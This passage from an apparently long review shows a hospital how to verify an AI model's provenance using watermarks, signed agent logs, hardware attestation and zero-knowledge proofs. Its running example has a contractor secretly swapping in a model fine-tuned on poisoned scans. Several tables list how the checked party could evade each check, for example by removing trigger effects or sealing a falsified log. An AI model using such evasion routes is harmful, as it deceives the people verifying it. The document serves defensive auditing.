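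The seals add moderate overhead. In one of the agent programs, they added about seven actions to each log, or 22%. Marked agents solved 26.9% of their tasks and unmarked agents solved 26.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zeng and colleagues consider signed logs preferable to TrajMark where a trusted logger can attach signatures and others preserve them. TrajMark is for logs that have lost their signatures. Anyone who holds its key can produce a valid log for any operator, and an old log with valid marks remains valid if someone presents it as the record of a different job.

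### False positives and reliance on the checked party

The four tasks differ in how well the verifier can control false positives and in how much the result depends on the honesty of the party being examined.

| Task | False-positive rate | What the checked party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Calculated from the author's random draws | Remove the triggers' effect, or misreport predictions from a closed model |
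| Deletion | Measured, unless the labels are random | Remove the pattern's effect and keep the rest |
| Outputs, origin | Calculated, if the text is independent of the key | Leave outputs unmarked, use the key elsewhere or refuse to answer |
| Outputs, tampering | Measured on intact texts | Mark an altered text afresh |
| Agent logs, operator | Calculated for a wrong key | Mark a log with any operator's number |
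| Agent logs, tampering | Measured on honest logs | Write a false log and seal it |

The calculated rates all come from a random secret that the tested object can't depend on unless somebody used the mark, so they carry over easily from training data to exams and texts. But the false-alarm rate of a tampering check, meaning how often an intact text or log fails, depends on the tokenizer, the software and the length of the text. Someone has to measure it under the conditions in which the hospital will use the check.

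The deletion test could use Cheng and colleagues' formula for trigger questions to calculate its false-positive rate. If the user planted eight patterns, each with a randomly drawn label, the formula would give the exact chance of a false complaint. This would not help detect a provider that removes the patterns but keeps the rest of the user's data.

Trigger questions depend least on the party being checked, because the exam's author holds the secret and can test for it with ordinary queries. The marks for outputs and logs depend most on that party, since the provider or the operator applies them. These marks can protect the hospital against someone who later alters a report or a log, but not against the company that wrote it. For the agent's log, the hospital could change this by running the marking software itself and keeping the key, so that the contractor's agent works inside a system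 the contractor doesn't control.

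## Combining watermarks with signatures, hardware attestation and proofs

Even if the hospital runs a check at every stage and every check passes, it can't conclude that the model answering its requests is the one the contractor trained on the approved scans. Each check examines one object, and none compares that object with the next.

### Five passes and a swapped model

The contractor trains model A on the approved scans and submits it for testing. An employee then trains A a little further on fifty poisoned scans, producing model B, which the contractor delivers.

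| Check | Object examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | The folder of scans | Pass |
| Test for use of the scans | Model A | Pass |
| Accuracy on held-back scans | Model A | Pass |
| Signature and fragile mark | Model B | Pass |
| Comparison of the host's answers with the hospital's copy | Model B | Pass |

All five results are correct. Nobody forged anything, since the contractor signed and watermarked B in the normal way. More accurate tests would not have revealed the swap, because it happened between evaluation and release, and no test checked that the evaluated model was the one released. Testing whether B was trained on the scans would not have revealed it either, because B was also trained on them.

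If the evaluator had recorded the digest of the weights that earned the score, the hospital could have detected the swap by comparing it with the digest in the release signature. Digests have to match in this way at every hand-over, from the signed scans to the model that the host loads. But if the contractor writes the records, it can put B's digest next to A's score, so the hospital also needs a reason to believe each record.

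Sun and Evans (2026), security researchers at Dell, describe similar problems in a working pipeline: a fragmented history, unverifiable training environments, unsigned models, and logs that someone could alter unnoticed. They combined existing tools for signing, attestation and record-keeping, which let them detect unverified or out-of-order stages.

### Signed records from protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. When a program starts there, the processor hashes its code. The processor can later sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains the hash, the program's results and a fresh number from the verifier. The fresh number prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation. The processor's manufacturer certifies the signing key.

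Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, use attestations to connect the stages of a pipeline:

1. Software running alongside the pipeline hashes every dataset and model that goes in or comes out.
2. The pipeline's code runs in protected hardware, and the software signs a record of the step and the hashes with a key generated there.
3. Each record includes a hash of the records for its inputs, so the records form a chain.
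4. A shared log stores the records and the expected hashes. It accepts new entries only at the end, and anyone who checks it can detect a change to an old one.

A verifier first checks the signatures and hashes, then checks the evidence about the hardware and program, and finally follows the chain back as far as its policy requires. For model B, the chain would lead to an extra training step on unapproved data or stop at a missing record. The hospital should refuse the model in either case.

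The team, all at Intel, built a prototype on Intel hardware and used it while fine-tuning a language model and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, though they call the measurements preliminary. They assume that the hardware, the log's operator and the people who verify the records can be trusted. If the operator enters the wrong expected hash, the wrong model will pass. The prototype also can't fully attest work on GPUs, which do most of the computation in training.

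### Attesting what each step computed

The records in *Atlas* show which steps a pipeline went through. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, attest the result of each step as well:

| Attestation | What the hardware signs together |
|---|---|
| Data | Digest of the training data, and a statistic such as the share of women |
| Training | Digests of the data, the settings, the model's design and the finished weights |
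| Evaluation | Digests of the weights and the test data, and the score |
| Answer | Digests of the weights, the input and the answer |

Duddu and colleagues note that one attestation may be of little use alone. Proof that a model gave a certain answer matters only if the verifier also knows how good the model is. The last three attestations all include the digest of the weights, so the verifier can use it to match them. In the example, the evaluation would have A's digest and the answers would have B's.

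Their system runs small classifiers on ordinary processors. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models on GPUs that have their own protected mode. It adds attestations for preparing data, fine-tuning, compression and chat sessions.

Large datasets stay on disk, outside the protected memory, so someone could change a record after the system hashes it and before training reads it. The system therefore hashes each record as training reads it. But training reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. A multiset hash avoids this by turning each record into a number and multiplying the numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime.

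Suppose three scans are converted to the numbers 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. Multiplied in any order, the numbers give 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. If someone replaces the second scan with one that converts to 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime and factors each record's position into its number, so swapping two records also changes the result.

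The supplier's manifest contains an ordinary hash and the training record contains a multiset hash, so the two can't be compared directly even when the data is identical. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a talk on both systems, Asokan solves this with a further attestation that computes both hashes from the same data. Another attestation connects the original data to the version prepared for training.

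### The cost of attestation

The table gives the extra time compared with running the same job in protected hardware without attestation, calculated from the timings in the two papers.

| Operation | Duddu and colleagues | Chantasantitam and colleagues, data in memory | Chantasantitam and colleagues, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing a statistic of the data | 0.4–2.1% | 0.02% | 74% |
| Preparing the data | – | 0.4% | 60% |
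| Training | Up to 0.3% | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.1% |
| Evaluation | Up to 0.35% | 0.1–2.6% | 0.2–12.6% |

Attestation slows short jobs proportionally more than long ones. Attesting a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B raised the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Chantasantitam and colleagues report this as a 66% overhead because they divide the added time by the total time, but the job took three times as long. Most of the added time was spent hashing the model. In a session of 50 prompts, which needs only one hash, attestation added 4% to 13% depending on the model.

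Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once and then using it to sign each answer. They report an overhead of 0.17% to 1.17%, but their timings imply 17% to 117%, so the published figures appear to be ratios mislabeled as percentages. The delay was still at most about a tenth of a second, which hardly matters for reading an X-ray.

These figures exclude the overhead of moving the job into protected hardware, which Spoczynski and colleagues cite as below 10% for models such as Llama 2.

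### What protected hardware can't establish

All three systems depend on the chip makers. If someone extracts a signing key from a processor, they can sign false attestations. *Atlas* and the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing. This exclusion is significant when the suspect is a hosting company that has the machine in its own building.

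Chantasantitam and colleagues used a formal verification tool to show that nobody can forge or replay messages in their protocol, provided the hardware works as assumed. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) notes that after the system has hashed the weights, an adversary may still replace them or divert the program so that its output no longer comes from the attested model. Asokan likewise lists attacks on a running program as a limitation, along with the restriction to one processor and one GPU, whereas large models train on many GPUs.

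An attestation also doesn't show that the program was a good choice. Duddu and colleagues give the example of a training method meant to protect privacy, where the attestation shows that the method's code ran but not that it is free of bugs. Like a signed manifest, an attestation can't reveal labels that were already wrong when the supplier signed the data.

More detailed records still require trust in whoever makes them. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) follows individual data samples through preparation, training and prediction, and tests this in clinical settings. A hospital could use it to find which predictions a faulty scan influenced. But the paper assumes that the operator doesn't bypass the logging, and suggests protected hardware as one way to deal with an operator who does.

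### Linking stages with proofs

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs in place of trust in a manufacturer. Each step in the pipeline checks the commitments from the previous step, does its own work, commits to the result and produces a proof that it did all this correctly. Separate proofs are more efficient than a single proof for the whole pipeline, which would require the provider to prove the training again for every answer.

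Balan and colleagues knew of no complete pipeline of this kind. One of the two main gaps they identified is between the original data and the numbers used in training. Proofs for edited images can partly fill this gap by showing that a smaller scan came from a signed original, without revealing the original. An early system needed 306 seconds to prove an edit to a 128-by-128-pixel image, and a later one was about 100 times as fast. Proofs for filtering and selecting data are much rarer.

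The other gap is between models A and B. A proof of training shows that an honestly trained model exists, and a proof of an answer shows that some model gave it, but these may be different models unless both proofs refer to the same committed weights. Matching the weights can be difficult because the two kinds of proof often round them differently. ZkAudit, the system for auditing hidden data and weights, connects the two proofs. Its audits cost between $108 and $8,456, depending on the question.

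Proofs remain slow for language models. Asokan cites a 2024 system that took about 13 minutes to prove one answer. Balan and colleagues describe returning the answer immediately and proving it later. This would suit a monthly audit of the hospital's host, but a doctor might already have acted on a false answer by the time the proof failed.

The verifier must trust the cryptography and, in some schemes, whoever generated the public starting values. The proofs hide the weights but usually reveal the model's design.

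Both approaches can also cover the source of the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a design called Props, in which software proves that records came from an approved source before passing them to protected hardware. The hardware then attaches the sources and the program's digest to the output.

### Whether a watermark can be the main evidence

Watermarks are most useful in a dispute with somebody who won't cooperate, since a data owner can't make a stranger train in protected hardware. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), the owner receives a set of marks made of invisible characters, commits to one and hides it in documents before releasing them. Later, the owner queries a suspect model and ranks the published mark against the unused ones, as with the decoy strings for training data. The trainer doesn't need to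 help or know about the test.

Marks can also outlast signed records. If a contributor discards its records, the chain of records has a gap, but the contributors' marks in *LineageMark* stay in the model. Deng and colleagues go further by chaining the marks to connect the stages of training.

*SPRINT* (2025) argues that attestation and proofs can give stronger guarantees but demand much more of the provider and often slow the system down. Its own method identifies the source of an image from natural traces, without the provider's help. The paper counts watermarks among the methods that require cooperation, since somebody has to add them. Watermarks therefore have the advantage that the verifier needs the provider's cooperation only once, which can be before the check.

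Other researchers, including Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, think after-the-fact tests are too weak to be the main evidence. Their 2026 *SoK* surveys federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. They include only zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware because they consider these the two established methods that produce verifiable evidence under their formal definition. They argue that testing the finished model can't replace evidence about how it was made, because some backdoors are undetectable. They also require each piece of evidence to be tied to the training round, the previous checkpoint and the agreed rules, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere. An ordinary trigger set isn't tied to any of these, so A, B and any later descendant could all give the same secret answers.

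Asokan calls tests based on machine learning "error-prone and not robust". His examples are proof-of-learning and attempts to infer statistics of the training data, so the criticism applies only partly to marks with randomly drawn secrets, whose false-positive rate can be calculated. It applies better to such marks' failure to detect some changes. vTune checks for fine-tuning by planting backdoors in the training data. Balan and colleagues similarly object that a positive result is statistical evidence that fine-tuning took place but doesn't show which method the trainer used.

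Much of this disagreement comes from considering different claims. A watermark may be the best available evidence of a model's origin when its maker won't cooperate, but it is a poor substitute for linked records in showing that a contractor followed a procedure and delivered the result unchanged. The hospital has a contract and can demand those records before it pays, so it should treat watermarks as a supplement.

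A second test is useful only if it can catch something the first one misses. Suppose a contractor might replace model A with model B, and hardware attestation would miss the swap 5% of the time. Adding an independent test that would miss it 20% of the time lowers the combined miss rate to 1%. But if the second test is a watermark whose key the contractor holds, a dishonest contractor can mark B as easily as A, and the combined miss rate stays at 5%.

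### Watermarks in regulation

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that no one can currently verify whether watermarks meet all the requirements of laws on labelling AI-generated content. Laws in California and the EU call for marks to be durable or robust as far as technically feasible, but no standard yet defines how much editing a mark must survive. Outsiders often can't run the detector either, so a company can announce a weak watermark and claim to comply.

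They illustrate the problem with a small test of four watermarks, using five outputs for each. For text and audio, the detectors found the mark in nine of ten unedited outputs but only one of 20 edited ones. For images and video, they found it in all ten unedited outputs and 19 of 20 edited ones. Five outputs per watermark are too few to rank the schemes. The unedited texts also scored only 0.505 to 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52, so almost any edit would have pushed them below it. The test does show that detection results can depend heavily on the threshold, which no law specifies.

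Nemecek and colleagues want regulators to set a minimum detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate on a named benchmark. Accredited laboratories would run the tests, and companies that failed or refused would face penalties. Similar arrangements exist for medical devices, where the US regulator accepts results from accredited laboratories.

They acknowledge that this would burden small developers and that no mark can resist an attacker with unlimited resources. Critics also worry that labelling some misleading content makes people trust the rest. Nemecek and colleagues reply that unaudited watermarks create the false confidence, but agree that watermarking can't establish provenance by itself.

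Their proposal concerns generated content, but the hospital's contract has the same weakness if it requires only "a secure watermark". The contract should name an independent tester and set a minimum detection rate for each forbidden change and a maximum false-alarm rate, which are the figures the hospital asks each developer for.

### A verification plan for the hospital

Before work starts, the hospital has an expert review the training program and records the program's digest. The hospital also draws the random seed, keeps any watermark keys itself and reserves test scans that the contractor never sees. The contract requires the contractor to train and serve the model in protected hardware.

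| Hand-over | Claim | Main evidence | Whether a watermark adds anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier to contractor | These are the approved scans | Signed manifest, with an attestation linking it to the data that training read | Only if the manifest gets lost, when a robust mark can help find it |
| Data to weights | The reviewed program made these weights from these scans alone | Attestation covering the data, program, settings, seed and weights | Little. Coin-flip pairs of scans give an independent check without altering any scan |
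| Weights to evaluation | The score belongs to these weights | The hospital hashes the delivered file and tests it on the reserved scans | No |
| Contractor to host | The host received the evaluated model | Signature on the same digest | No, unless the host needs to repair a damaged file without a spare copy |
| Host to hospital | This model answers the requests | Attestation of the loaded weights, and random rechecks of real scans on the hospital's own copy | Sensitive test images may catch small changes that ordinary scans miss |
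| Answer to patient record | The entry is what the model returned | Signed answer, and the hospital's saved copy | Not for a label. A mark may help trace a drafted report that has left the hospital |

The hospital must then compare the digests from one row to the next. In the example, the training attestation would have A's digest and the delivered file would have B's, so the hospital would reject the file before evaluating it. The random rechecks are useful because they don't depend on the chip maker and would catch a host that swapped the weights after the attestation, if the swap changed enough answers.

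*AI Model Passport* (2025) proposes a standard format for such records in healthcare, with software that collects them automatically from data preparation to monitoring. The hospital could store its findings in this form, as long as each one is worded no more strongly than its evidence allows:

| Stage | Finding the evidence supports | Finding that overstates it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "The scans used in training match the supplier's signed manifest." | "The training data is sound." |
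| Training | "The reviewed program produced these weights from those scans, provided the hardware worked as specified." | "The model has no backdoor." |
| Evaluation | "These weights classified 94% of 2,000 reserved scans correctly." | "The model is 94% accurate." |
| Serving | "The host loaded these weights on 4 May, and 299 randomly chosen answers from that month matched our copy." | "The host always runs the approved model." |
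| Patient record | "The entry matches the answer that the host signed." | "The diagnosis is correct." |
| Watermark, if used | "The model carries the contractor's mark and very probably descends from the contractor's model." | "This is the approved model." |

If the contractor can't train in protected hardware or supply a proof, the training entry has to read, "The contractor reports that it trained the model on the approved scans." The coin-flip pairs are then the main independent evidence for that stage. If they give a strong result, the hospital can add, "The model shows a statistical trace of these scans. This does not rule out other training data."
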